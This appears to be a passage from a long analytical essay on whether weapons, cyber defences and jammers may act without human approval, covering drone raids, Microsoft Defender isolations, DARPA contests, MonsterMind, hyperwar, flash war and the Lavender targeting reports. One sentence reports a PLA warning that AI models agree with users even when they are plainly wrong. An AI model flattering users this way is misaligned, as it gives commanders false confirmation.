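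The domestic rules also deal with a different problem from the one in Ukraine. According to Breaking Defense, about 420 drone incursions over American bases were reported in the year to September 2025, little more than one a day across the whole country. Most drones near an American base are probably not about to attack, and a commander who sees one at a time has time to check it. A mass attack would leave less time. 256 Today's *'We are ill-equipped'* reports that Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, deputy head of the command that defends North America, answered "No" when asked whether the command had the sensors, authorities and decision speed to respond to a drone swarm.

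Armed forces rarely publish their wartime rules of engagement, so the domestic documents don't show what an American crew in the Gulf may do or whether a Ukrainian crew has to approve each shot.

### Decoys, friendly aircraft and airliners

Attackers mix decoys with armed drones to waste the defenders' attention and ammunition. Shooting at a decoy by mistake kills nobody, so decoys do little to strengthen the moral case for checking each track. The practical case is stronger, because if 20 of the 60 drones are decoys, a defence that fires one interceptor at each drone wastes a third of the interceptors it fires.

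The choice of which weapon to fire at each target matters most when missiles are scarce. A Ukrainian air force spokesman told reporters in April 2026 that only Patriot could reliably shoot down ballistic missiles and that Ukraine desperately needed more Patriot interceptors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An automatic system that used those interceptors on cheap drones could leave a city without a reliable defense against ballistic missiles an hour later. A commander can prevent that with a rule that reserves Patriot for ballistic missiles, but somebody has to decide when an exception is justified.

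Large drone raids make defenders more likely to mistake an aircraft with people aboard for a drone, because the fighters and helicopters they send up to hunt drones fly among the targets. Three American F-15Es were shot down, and reports relayed by AVweb suggest that a Kuwaiti pilot did it while responding to drones. If so, a human in a cockpit made the mistake, and requiring human approval would not obviously have prevented it.

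Friendly drones may be even harder to protect, because small ones may not carry identification equipment and can look just like the enemy's. Keeping them out of an area for ten minutes would make group approval safer, but the defence might need them there as interceptors. Closing the airspace to airliners removes the more serious danger of shooting one down. Iran failed to do this before it shot down Flight 752. Keeping a city's airport closed every night of a long war would be very expensive, though.

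### Whether numbers force full automation

The argument for automatic fire is that late approval gets people killed. By the earlier formula for layered defence, if each layer stops 70 per cent of the drones that reach it, between one and two of the 60 get through three layers on average. If slow approval keeps the outermost layer from firing, five or six do. Even with automatic fire, at least one drone will probably get through, since three layers firing without delay stop all 60 only about 19 per cent of the time.

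Commanders can save the same seconds in several other ways, the simplest of which is to use more operators, who can work away from the base if the network is reliable. Six people are a small expense for an airfield or a city. They would have to train together, though, and the network would have to keep two of them from approving shots at the same drone while nobody looks at another.

Layers also leave fewer decisions for the inner crew. If an outer layer stops 70 per cent of 60 drones, the inner crew has 18 to check and can manage with two operators. People can approve the outer layer's shots too, because those drones are still minutes away.

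Some weapons affect many drones at once. A jammer can cut radio links or satellite navigation over a wide area, and a high-power microwave weapon can damage the electronics of every drone in its beam. An operator can then make one decision for the whole group, which takes no longer for 60 drones than for six. However, a microwave beam also hits any friendly drone in its path, and jamming may disrupt an airport. Jamming may also fail to stop drones that navigate without radio signals.

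Passive protection requires no decision to fire. Pentagon guidance described by Task & Purpose, a military news site, recommends nets, roofs and other barriers, as well as making sites harder to see from outside. A roof over a parked aircraft can stop a small drone and lets an operator wait a little longer before shooting. It won't stop a large drone with a heavy warhead, and covering a whole city this way isn't possible.

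The remaining option is for a person to approve fire against the whole raid at once. I expect this to be the hardest option to distinguish from full automation in practice, because the computer chooses every target in both. But under raid approval, a person has looked at this particular attack, knows roughly what else is in the air, and can set limits that expire. For example, an officer might authorise fire for five minutes at tracks below 2,000 metres approaching from the east at 30 to 70 metres per second.

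Small units have the fewest alternatives to group approval and automatic fire. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a CNAS report on drone defence, argues that every unit will need to defend itself against small drones, including units with no air-defence specialists. Suppose a platoon first notices 60 drones a kilometre away, flying toward it at 30 metres per second. They would arrive in 33 seconds. Each operator could finish only two checks in that time, so the platoon would need 30 operators, which is roughly everyone in it. Because it can't approve each target separately, the platoon leader has to approve the whole group at once or authorise automatic fire beforehand. An airfield that can track the same number of drones for ten minutes has time to approve each target separately.

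## Automatic response in cyber defence and electronic warfare

Network defenders have authorised automatic responses in advance for decades, much as a platoon leader might authorise automatic fire. A firewall drops unwanted traffic without anyone approving each decision. Military jammers also select their response to an enemy radar faster than a person could. Both seem to be precedents for automatic fire, but how strongly they support it depends on what the machine does and whom it affects.

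### Blocking, isolating and striking back

Automatic cyber defence can mean blocking hostile traffic, isolating the defender's own computers or accounts so that an intruder can't use them, or striking back at the computer the attack seems to come from. Blocking the wrong traffic may lose an email, and isolating the wrong computer or account stops an employee from working, but striking back at the wrong computer damages someone else's machine.

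Microsoft gives a second-by-second account of how its Defender security software isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, in 2026. An employee had opened a malicious file, and two detection engines issued alerts at 09:23:20. Defender took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose a response, another 14 to start it, and 12 more to cut the computer off from the network. No analyst did anything during those 128 seconds. The isolation would expire automatically, and an analyst could lift it sooner.

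That is slow compared with most of the engagements discussed so far. A subsonic missile takes 92 seconds to get from the horizon to the ship. An analyst who was already watching could have approved the isolation in 30 seconds, which would have lengthened the response by about a quarter. Microsoft argues that waiting for a human might have let the attacker steal passwords and gain a lasting foothold. With a team as small as QNET's, the wait could have been far longer than 30 seconds. The argument for automation here is largely about staffing, so it is weaker for a warship in dangerous waters, which has people at the consoles all night.

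People had much longer to respond in another case, from March 2026. Microsoft (2026) describes an attacker who triggered alerts while mapping a network on the first day, then used stolen credentials to move between computers on the second. Microsoft Defender then automatically acted against five accounts, blocking thousands of login attempts. Although there were too many logins for anyone to judge one by one, a person could have approved the action against the five accounts.

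According to Microsoft, which sells the product, at least 99 per cent of the detections behind such actions are correct, though the figure may be lower for some customers. In the earlier model of expected harm, if p is 0.99, acting is the better default unless a wrongful isolation is more than 99 times as bad as a missed attack. Wrongly isolating an office laptop would rarely be that harmful, but wrongly isolating a computer that a hospital needs during surgery might be. Owners can exclude such machines beforehand, although Microsoft advises against it because exclusions weaken the defence.

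In *Chapter 3*, a 2026 survey by the security company Darktrace, 14 per cent of security professionals said they let AI take some corrective actions independently, while 70 per cent required human approval. Some of the 70 per cent may have more automation than they realise because, as with Patriot and Phalanx, a mode's name does not reliably indicate whether a person makes the decision. In Microsoft's settings, even the level called "semi" allows automatic attack disruption without manual approval.

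In July 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out plans for a Cyber Shield, in which some AI agents would probe important networks for weaknesses while others defended the networks in real time. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that the organisations that own the networks would keep control of the agents. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but the fully autonomous repair the plan calls for does not, and the NCSC gave no timeline.

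The NCSC's reason is that AI can already cut an attacker's reconnaissance from weeks to minutes. But in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September, Dave Chismon says that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. He quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs one method that works, whereas a defender who wants to change a hospital's server must satisfy the people who depend on it. According to DIGIT, the NCSC advises organisations to base the amount of human involvement on the possible consequences of an agent acting unexpectedly, and to specify when an agent must stop and ask for approval.

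### DARPA's two challenges

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two contests for machines that defend software without human help. The first, the Cyber Grand Challenge, held its final in Las Vegas in August 2016. More than 100 American entrants had registered, and seven reached the final, according to Brumley (2018), whose company built the winning machine. For almost ten hours the machines searched unfamiliar programs for flaws, patched their own copies and attacked their opponents' copies. DARPA (2016) said they had to find and patch flaws within seconds, a job that usually took months.

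These machines both defended and attacked, so the contest is the closer precedent for weapons. But DARPA had removed most of what makes an automatic attack dangerous. The programs were written for the event and ran on a special testbed, every target belonged to a known opponent, and no bystander depended on the programs. Even so, a machine could lose points by patching a flaw that nobody was exploiting, because replacing a program took it offline.

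The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software of the kind that hospitals and energy companies rely on. According to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), the rules strictly prohibited human interaction and rewarded finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them correctly. The winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), describes fixed budgets for language models and cloud computing, and time limits of six or twelve hours. In the final, the systems found 54 of the flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes per patch on average.

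DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) presents the contest as proof that autonomous systems can secure important software. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of the contest, also concludes that such systems can find and patch flaws at scale, but it reports a persistent gap between what the techniques can do and how reliably whole systems work.

The second contest had no opponents to attack, so it provides little evidence about automatic retaliation. It shows that machines can do some defensive work before an attack begins. If a machine writes a patch in 45 minutes, an engineer can usually spend another ten minutes reading it. The delay would be a mistake only if an attacker was about to use the flaw the patch fixes, which is becoming more likely as attackers automate their searches for flaws.

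### MonsterMind and automatic retaliation

The best-known report of automatic retaliation comes from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked US National Security Agency (NSA) secrets. In a 2014 interview with James Bamford for Wired, he described a programme called MonsterMind. According to Zetter (2014), the NSA was developing this software to search huge stores of metadata for signs of a foreign cyberattack and stop it instantly, and it could also be used to retaliate. Wired's article, as quoted in Statewatch's *USA*, called blocking an attack at the border a "kill". That part of the programme was only a very large firewall, but retaliation without a human decision would have been new.

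The evidence on MonsterMind is thin. It consists mainly of Snowden's account, and the NSA declined to comment on specifics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. Later accounts differ on how far the work had progressed. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) describes a system that the NSA was building, while *Edward Snowden Leaks Onto The Cover Of Wired, Reveals Autonomous NSA Weapon* (2014) describes one that could already retaliate. No public evidence shows that MonsterMind ever retaliated, so it is best treated as a reported proposal.

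Snowden's main objection was that attackers can disguise where an attack comes from. Somebody in China could make it look Russian, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." Retaliation could hit innocent people even when the software traces the traffic correctly. If an attacker hijacked 1,000 computers in homes, schools and clinics and used them against one target, a perfect trace would lead to those computers, whose owners are also victims.

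Retaliation also gains less from speed than blocking does. Once a defender has blocked an attack, the intruder is no longer doing damage by that route, and people can take days to find out who was responsible. The exception is a flood of traffic too large to block, where the defender has reason to act quickly because disabling the source might be the only way to stop it. Whether that would count as defence or counter-attack is disputed.

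### How a jammer learns

Electronic warfare includes jamming or deceiving an enemy's radars and radios. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse. A jammer on an aircraft can record the pulse and send back a copy that is slightly late. Each microsecond of delay makes the aircraft seem 150 metres further away, so the jammer can lead the radar's track away from the real aircraft by gradually increasing the delay. If the radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, the jammer has to respond every millisecond, which is too fast for a person to approve each response.

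Conventional jammers identify a radar, look it up in a library and use the countermeasure that engineers prepared for it. According to DARPA, this works less well against modern digital radars, because their operators can reprogram them to send signals that no library contains. DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC) set out to generate countermeasures against unknown radars automatically, in flight. A sister programme, BLADE, did the same for radio communications.

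Engineers call this approach cognitive electronic warfare. The system senses an unfamiliar radar signal and measures features such as its frequency and pulse spacing. It uses these to infer what the radar is doing, such as searching the sky or guiding a missile. It then chooses or constructs a countermeasure, transmits it and monitors the effect. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, quotes DARPA manager Paul Tilghman as saying that all of this happens in real time.

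Learning from the effect is difficult because the jammer can't see the enemy's screen and has to infer success from changes in the signal, such as a radar's switch from tracking back to searching. Suppose a countermeasure has a 50 per cent chance of working against a new radar. If it works, the radar returns to searching 80 per cent of the time, and if it doesn't, the radar still does so 20 per cent of the time for other reasons. After the radar has returned to searching once, the chance that the countermeasure works rises to 80 per cent, and after a second time it rises to 94 per cent.

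An enemy who understands this can exploit it. A radar crew could deliberately go back to searching when the jammer tries a useless technique, so that the jammer learns to rely on it, and then ignore the technique when it matters. A person might notice the trick when reviewing the mission afterwards, but probably not during the flight.

People still set the outer limits. They can decide whether a jammer may transmit at all, since transmitting can reveal its position, and they can prohibit certain frequencies. Within those limits the machine works under advance authorisation, as Aegis does in Auto-Special. However, the software can invent new countermeasures, which nobody can read beforehand the way an Aegis crew can read its system's rules.

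### What armed forces have fielded

Automatic jamming from a library has been in service for decades. When a new radar appears, specialists on the ground usually analyse recordings of it and send out an update. Colonel Josh Koslov, who commanded the US Air Force wing responsible for this work, once called a three-hour update a "moonshot", but by June 2024 he considered it within reach (Losey, 2024, *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*). An update within three hours would help the next mission but not an aircraft that has already met the radar.

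It is harder to establish whether any jammer in service can learn during a mission. DARPA extended one ARC contract by $13.3 million in 2016, according to BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016). The US Navy later placed a $58.9 million order to develop adaptive countermeasures for the jammer on its F/A-18 fighters. Both contracts paid for development, so they don't establish that a jammer with this ability is in service. In Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare*, a Lockheed Martin director said the second version of the Navy's shipboard system, SEWIP, was designed to deal with adaptive radars. That version is at sea, but it mainly detects and identifies signals rather than jamming them.

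Public sources document fielded jammers that choose a response automatically, and programmes to build jammers that invent new responses. They don't confirm that jammers of the second kind have been used in combat. Because armed forces keep the abilities of their jammers secret, the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that none have been.

### Five comparisons with weapons

| | Isolating one's own computer | Striking back at the apparent source | Jamming | Firing an interceptor |
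|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person undo it? | Usually | Often not | The signal, but not always its effects | No |
| Could it kill? | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Directly |
| What must the defender be sure of? | That the computer is compromised | Who is attacking, and from where | What is sending the signal | What the object is |
| Who else might it harm? | The owner's staff and customers | Owners of hijacked computers | Others who use the same frequencies | People in aircraft or under debris |
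| Does it stay within one's own network? | Yes | No | No | No |

The largest difference between the QNET and Patriot cases is reversibility. If the system at QNET had made a mistake, an employee would have lost some working time, and the isolation would have ended even if nobody had noticed the error. If Patriot had been right 99 per cent of the time in 2003, it would have greatly improved on its record of nine correct engagements out of 11, but each remaining error could still have killed an aircrew, and no later review could have undone that. Cyber defenders can let the machine act first and have a person check afterwards because that person can still change the outcome.

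Reversing an automatic response in cyber defence doesn't always undo the harm it caused. If the response disconnects a hospital computer, staff can reconnect it, but they can't undo an operation that went wrong while the records were unavailable. Similarly, an operator can switch off a jammer instantly, but a drone that has lost its radio link may already have fallen on someone.

Cyber defence and electronic warfare are closer to air defence in lethality than they first appear. An interceptor that hits an incoming missile may kill nobody, and jamming satellite navigation near an airport can endanger hundreds of people. The difference is in the consequences of error. A security program that mistakes an ordinary user for an intruder locks that person out, while an air-defence computer that mistakes an airliner for a missile can kill everyone aboard.

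Of the four actions, only retaliation requires certainty about who the attacker is. A ship's crew can shoot down a missile without knowing who launched it, just as QNET could respond to the malicious file without identifying who wrote it. In this respect, intercepting a missile is more like isolating a computer than hacking back. But the crew do need to know what the object is, and most of the wrongful shootings described earlier began with a misidentified object.

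Any of these actions can harm third parties, and an enemy may deliberately bring this about. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) cites a SANS Institute paper warning that an attacker could, in certain conditions, use automatic response to disable all of an organisation's user accounts. Decoy drones exploit air defences in a similar way. If automatic systems on both sides could strike outside their own networks, a false alarm might also lead one side to strike and the other to retaliate before anyone had checked the alarm.

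An organisation that isolates its own computers has authority over them and can warn its staff in advance, but nobody has that kind of authority over everyone beneath an interceptor's path or within range of a jammer. The nearest military equivalent is a closed test range, or a stretch of sea from which the defender has excluded all other traffic.

The cyber precedent therefore fits the steps before a shot better than the shot itself. A ship's computer could sound the alarm, turn the radar toward a new track and prepare a launcher, and the crew could reverse all of that a minute later. Launching chaff is nearly as safe if no friendly ship is close by. On the Sheffield and the Stark, where the crews hardly reacted, automatic steps like these might have saved lives without letting a computer fire a missile.

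## The claim that war as a whole will outpace human thought

In a 2017 article for the US Naval Institute's magazine Proceedings, John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, head of the AI company SparkCognition, predicted "hyperwar", in which combat as a whole, and not only a single shot or raid, moves faster than people can think. If they are right, a force that insists on human approval will eventually lose, however well its officers use the seconds they have in each engagement.

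### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

Allen and Husain start from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat decisions that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed. HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025) calls it one of the most widely cited and debated ideas in modern military thought. In Allen and Husain's 2017 definition of hyperwar, which the American Security Project quotes, human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop, so responses become nearly instantaneous.

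*When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting to the reality*, an extract from Husain and Allen's later book, explains why they expect a machine-run force to win. Software doesn't tire and is cheap to copy, so a force could make as many decisions as it needed. Machines could gather many weapons at one point, strike, and scatter before the enemy could reinforce. Robots also need no food or medical evacuation.

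Husain was less absolute in an interview for C4ISRNET's article *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). He said that people would still choose whether to start a war and that commanders could still supply the intent behind operations. He thought a person might have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflicts. In his view, reducing human control too far too soon would compromise safety, but keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to faster enemies.

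Some Chinese military writers have a similar idea, the "battlefield singularity". *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report by Kania (2017), describes it as the point at which the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. Commanders would then keep ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Kania's article for The Strategy Bridge cites a March 2016 piece by Chen Hanghui on a Chinese military website for the idea. She found no agreed theory of AI in war within the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

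The same month, the computer program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and influential PLA strategists concluded that AI could take on a central role in wartime decisions. But Go is poor evidence that speed will decide wars. The players take turns, so a fast player can't move twice while a slow one is thinking, and both can see the whole board.

In December 2025, Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that Robert Work had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines make bad decisions, but faster. The question worries many American officials.

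Together, these ideas form an argument:

1. Machines shorten each military decision.
2. The side that decides faster wins.
3. Opponents will therefore let machines decide.
4. A side that keeps human approval will therefore lose.

### How much of a war is decision time

Machines clearly shorten some decisions, as the Aegis demonstration showed. How much that speeds up the fighting depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose an air strike takes 40 minutes from the first sighting of the target to the explosion, and people spend ten of those minutes deciding. An instant decision would shorten the strike by a quarter. But if a gun crew spends 12 seconds of a 15-second engagement on approval, an instant decision would shorten the engagement by four-fifths.

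Campaigns are more like the air strike. Ships need days to cross an ocean, and an army that has run out of shells has to wait for more. Husain and Allen expect robots to simplify supply because robots mainly need energy and ammunition, but fuel and ammunition already make up much of what armies carry. Scharre takes the singularity seriously, but he told 80,000 Hours that production, transport and maintenance would still constrain an automated force. He also expects that people will have to suffer and die before governments agree to end a war, even if robots do much of the fighting.

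The war in Ukraine has lasted more than four and a half years. Scharre said in 2025 that people still controlled most of the drones there remotely and that the front was fairly static. Drones had helped to slow the armies down, because faster detection of targets meant that neither side could gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them. The war shows that a conflict can use a great deal of fast technology and still move slowly, but it is not a test of hyperwar, since neither side has automated most of its forces.

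The 2026 war with Iran slowed sharply after its first two days. The Emirates' figures given earlier work out to about 270 drones a day in those two days and roughly 50 a day for the rest of March. The two totals count slightly different things (drones detected and drones engaged), but that doesn't explain such a large drop. Shortages, destroyed launchers or a choice to save drones for later are more likely causes than slow decisions in Tehran.

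### When a faster but worse decision wins

The answer to Work's question depends partly on how long weapons take to arrive. Suppose two forces have 20 missiles each. One uses a computer that chooses a target every 3 seconds and is right half the time. The other relies on an officer who takes 30 seconds per target and is right 90 per cent of the time. If every missile hits what it is aimed at, the computer's side finishes firing in one minute and hits ten correct targets, while the officer's side takes ten minutes and hits 18.

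At very short range, the officer's side may not have ten minutes. After one minute it has fired two missiles, and the enemy has already hit ten of the side's launchers or other targets. But if missiles take five minutes to arrive, the officer can fire ten before the first enemy missile lands, and on average nine of them will hit the right target. The computer's speed then gives it very little advantage. The officer's side could also match the computer's pace by having ten officers choose targets in parallel.

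Speed therefore helps most when weapons arrive quickly and the first hits stop the enemy from shooting back. The example also assumes that a bad decision only wastes a missile, when in a real war it could kill civilians or friendly troops, or bring another country into the fighting.

Allen and Husain can reply that a few fast exchanges may settle a battle before supply or politics matter. Scharre gives the example of a war over Taiwan, which the US military expects China to open with huge missile salvos against air bases. If the missiles destroy the aircraft on the ground, they may decide a war that might otherwise have lasted for years.

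This is a good reply, but in that battle only the interception of the arriving missiles leaves no time for human thought. If enough of its force survives, the defender could take hours to decide where to strike back, and it could make survival more likely by building shelters and spreading aircraft over more airfields beforehand. The example supports automating missile defence more than automating the war that follows.

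Some writers doubt that machines can make the larger decisions well at any speed. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that AI can't reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation, and that its spread makes human involvement more important. AI has improved greatly since 2022, so general claims about its limits may not last. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that an armed force that becomes very efficient at processing targets may stop asking whether the strikes are achieving anything, a problem that better software might not solve.

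### Whether opponents will delegate

Chinese official statements don't support the assumption that China will hand its decisions to machines. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that the PLA prefers a model in which "humans plan and AI executes" and commanders make the final decisions. In 2026, the PLA's newspaper warned that AI models' tendency to agree with users, even when the users are plainly wrong, posed a "severe threat" to command, according to the South China Morning Post.

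These statements are easy to make in peacetime, and a losing army might abandon them. "Humans plan and AI executes" could also describe many different divisions of work. Even Husain and Allen expect people to give broad instructions and machines to carry them out, although they would give machines much of the planning too.

According to Kania, the PLA's leaders tend to distrust subordinates and keep decisions at the top, so they might prefer a machine to a junior officer or refuse to give authority to either. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* lists unreliable systems, poor data and a shortage of talent as obstacles. It adds that continued corruption among senior officers could make AI attractive as a way to bypass disloyal ones.

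American evidence is mixed too. Scharre says senior US officers generally want to keep humans in the loop. Lawfare quotes Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins", but he was talking about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI. A military can adopt AI quickly and still give its officers time to decide.

Scharre thought in 2025 that the shift to machine-speed war might take several decades, mostly because armed forces are slow to change. He pointed out that US Air Force drone pilots wear flight suits and sit in something like a cockpit on the ground. The Army is less attached to the role of pilot, so it gave the job to enlisted operators and adopted automatic take-off and landing sooner. AI may improve much faster than armed forces can adopt it, though a war going badly would give them a strong reason to move faster.

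The argument can also influence governments before any opponent has delegated decisions to machines. According to Kania, PLA writers formed their early ideas about AI partly by studying American programmes. American writers now cite the Chinese idea of a singularity when they discuss the pressure to automate, so each side can mistake the other's speculation for a plan. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that an AI arms race exists, but warns that countries that believe in one may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

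### When approval becomes a handicap

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security site, makes the most forceful case against human approval. It argues that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, and that full human control against a machine-speed adversary "guarantees we lose". The article applies this argument to a limited class of decisions, starting with cyber defence, where mistakes are less likely to kill.

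The article is more persuasive about rubber-stamping, its term for the hurried approval that Wesley and Poynton also criticise. It proposes either slowing the system or narrowing its scope until the person can do a real check, or admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the safeguards accordingly.

The claim that a force will lose if it keeps human approval is too strong, because the force can keep approval wherever that isn't what delays it. A navy captain can authorise automatic fire at incoming missiles for the next five minutes and lose no time to a faster enemy. The navy can then spend two days deciding whether to bomb the port the missiles came from. Requiring approval would make a force lose only if the delay does more harm than the mistakes it prevents would, and if commanders can't make up the time by detecting the attack earlier, adding staff or approving targets in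 groups.

Forces can also choose to slow a war down, so the faster side doesn't always set the pace. Hidden or mobile launchers are harder to destroy, so forces that have them don't need to fire immediately. Insurgents have long refused to fight quick battles against better-equipped armies. But an army that hides to slow a war down may have to give up ground.

### Flash war

Scharre also worries about what happens when automated forces from both sides meet. He calls the danger a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indexes fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. US regulators found that a large automated sell order had hit the market when traders were already nervous, and that trading programs had then rapidly bought and sold the same contracts among themselves. The fall in the main futures market stopped after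 an automatic five-second pause in trading.

Automated weapons could interact in a similar way. Suppose unmanned boats from Navy A and Navy B patrol the same strait. Navy A's software aims a targeting radar at any boat that comes within 5 km. Navy B's software jams any radar that targets its boats, and Navy A's software fires at anything that jams its radar. If each reaction takes a second, Navy A opens fire three seconds after the boats come within 5 km of each other. Each rule has a sensible defensive purpose. Navy A might not find the problem by testing its own boats alone, because rivals don't tell each other their rules.

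Officers would then have to work out whether the other navy had meant to attack. Scharre adds that governments can give people deliberately vague orders in a crisis, such as to defend themselves without starting a war. He is not confident that machines would understand the consequences of their actions as people do.

The comparison with markets makes a flash war look faster than it would probably be. Trading programs can exchange orders thousands of times without running out of anything, but boats run out of ammunition, and a missile aimed at a distant base takes minutes to arrive. A flash skirmish is therefore easier to imagine than a flash war, unless both sides have also automated their longer-range strikes.

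Governments can also decide that a deadly incident was a mistake. The United States accepted Iraq's explanation that the attack on the Stark was an accident. No machine was set to retaliate automatically, so American officials had time to ask for an explanation.

In other respects, a flash war would be worse than a flash crash. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices in 2010, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. Low prices attract buyers, which helps a market recover, while casualties may make leaders want revenge. Markets also have an authority that can stop everyone at once. Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) notes that regulators use circuit breakers to halt trading in a share whose price moves too fast, and that battlefields have no equivalent.

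The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that armed forces should learn from these circuit breakers. A navy could install one on its own side, for instance by letting each boat fire once and then requiring a person to renew permission. That would be dangerous if the enemy really was attacking. The navy could reduce the danger by limiting only shots at other vessels and leaving its boats free to intercept incoming missiles.

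Nobody has publicly documented a war that started this way. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history of one, a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China in 2024. Neither side in the story has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and the leaders themselves authorise the exchange. Fiction can't show how likely this is, but a ban on autonomous weapons would clearly not remove every way machines could hurry people into war.

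### Time pressure that commanders create

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) study AI systems that only advise a person, who makes the decision. They distinguish between inherent time pressure, where the attack itself leaves little time to decide, and induced time pressure, which superiors create by expecting people to keep up with the machine.

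Amoroso and colleagues give nuclear warning as an example of an inherent shortage of time, because a missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Supporters of AI hope it will detect launches sooner and so give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would have to check for a rare but catastrophic false alarm, which could use up the time gained.

Their example of an induced shortage is Israel's reported use of AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. According to anonymous sources quoted in +972 Magazine and Local Call, automation raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source said that staff felt judged by how many targets they produced. Another said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although the system was wrong in about 10 per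 cent of cases. The Israeli military has disputed these accounts and says that analysts check targets independently.

If the sources are right, the 20-second checks had little to do with the speed of combat. The figures of 100 targets a day and 20 seconds per check come from accounts of different systems, but they give a sense of scale. Five reviewers working eight-hour shifts could spend 24 minutes on each of 100 daily targets. Some targets might have moved in the meantime, and a longer list would have needed more reviewers, but an army can hire and train them. The crew of the Gravely could not add reviewers when a cruise missile was about a mile from their ship.

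Accounts of "machine-speed war" often fail to distinguish between two situations that have both occurred in wars since 2022. In one, a missile must be intercepted in the last seconds of its flight, which leaves no time for a careful human decision. In the other, AI produces longer lists of buildings or people to bomb, but usually doesn't make any one target more urgent.

Amoroso and colleagues want states to restrain "AI speed" itself. They recommend software that slows people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training that teaches operators to doubt the machine. They would prefer a treaty that requires these measures, but they acknowledge that relations between the major powers make one unlikely soon, so they suggest that states start with their own military manuals.

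The proposed compulsory delay suits target lists much better than missile defence, where it could lead to the loss of a ship. An army that takes 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds to review a building on its list will seldom lose a battle because of the delay, and may avoid bombing the wrong building.

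## What makes a weapon defensive

Proposals to restrict autonomous weapons often make an exception for defence. ARI would exempt systems that engage inbound munitions from its five-second minimum, on the grounds that physics, not military doctrine, sets the time available. Such an exception needs a test for which weapons count as defensive. People use the word in at least four senses, and the same weapon can be defensive in one sense but not in another.

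### Four meanings of "defensive"

"Defensive" can describe what engineers built a weapon to do. Trophy is built to stop rockets and would be of little use for attacking a town. Other designs are harder to classify. The Phalanx gun, for example, stops missiles but can also fire at small boats. Kleczkowska (2023), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, says that whether a weapon's autonomy serves defence or attack depends partly on the task people give it.

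"Defensive" can also describe what the weapon hits. *The Irony of the Iron Dome* (Richemond-Barak and Feinberg, 2016) calls a system "strictly defensive" if it gives its user no immediate offensive advantage and does not directly harm enemy soldiers or civilians. Iron Dome meets this definition when it protects towns from rockets, but ordinary air defence does not, because shooting down an aircraft can kill its crew.

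"Defensive" can also refer to timing. In this sense, a defensive shot responds to an attack that has already begun, such as a missile in flight, rather than one the enemy may launch later.

Finally, "defensive" can describe the war. International law has separate rules for whether a state may use force and how it may fight, as Aviv Yeini (2022) explains. The first set forbids force except in self-defence or with the authority of the UN Security Council.

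Suppose a destroyer in an invading fleet shoots down a missile fired by the invaded country. The destroyer's weapon is defensive in its design, target and timing, but the ship is taking part in an unlawful war. If the invaded country then bombs the fleet's home port, it is lawfully defending itself, but it is using offensive weapons against people who may not be attacking anyone at the time.

A weapon that only stops other weapons can make an attack more attractive. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. One fear, which Richemond-Barak and Feinberg mention, was that such defences might encourage a first strike, since a country that can stop most of the retaliation has less to lose by attacking.

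### Why a defensive shot is still an attack

A shot that is defensive in any of these senses is still subject to IHL, because Additional Protocol I defines attacks to include violence in defence. HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), a restatement of the law by experts convened by a Harvard programme, uses the same definition and counts active defence as a combat operation.

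A protective motive makes no difference either. Few lawyers accept the argument that an attack requires a purpose of causing harm, according to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in a legal reference work on cyber operations. The Protocol's definition of an attack also does not distinguish between the side that started a war and the side defending itself. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia restated that definition in its 2005 Strugar judgment, which is quoted in a Case Matrix Network guide to proving war crimes.

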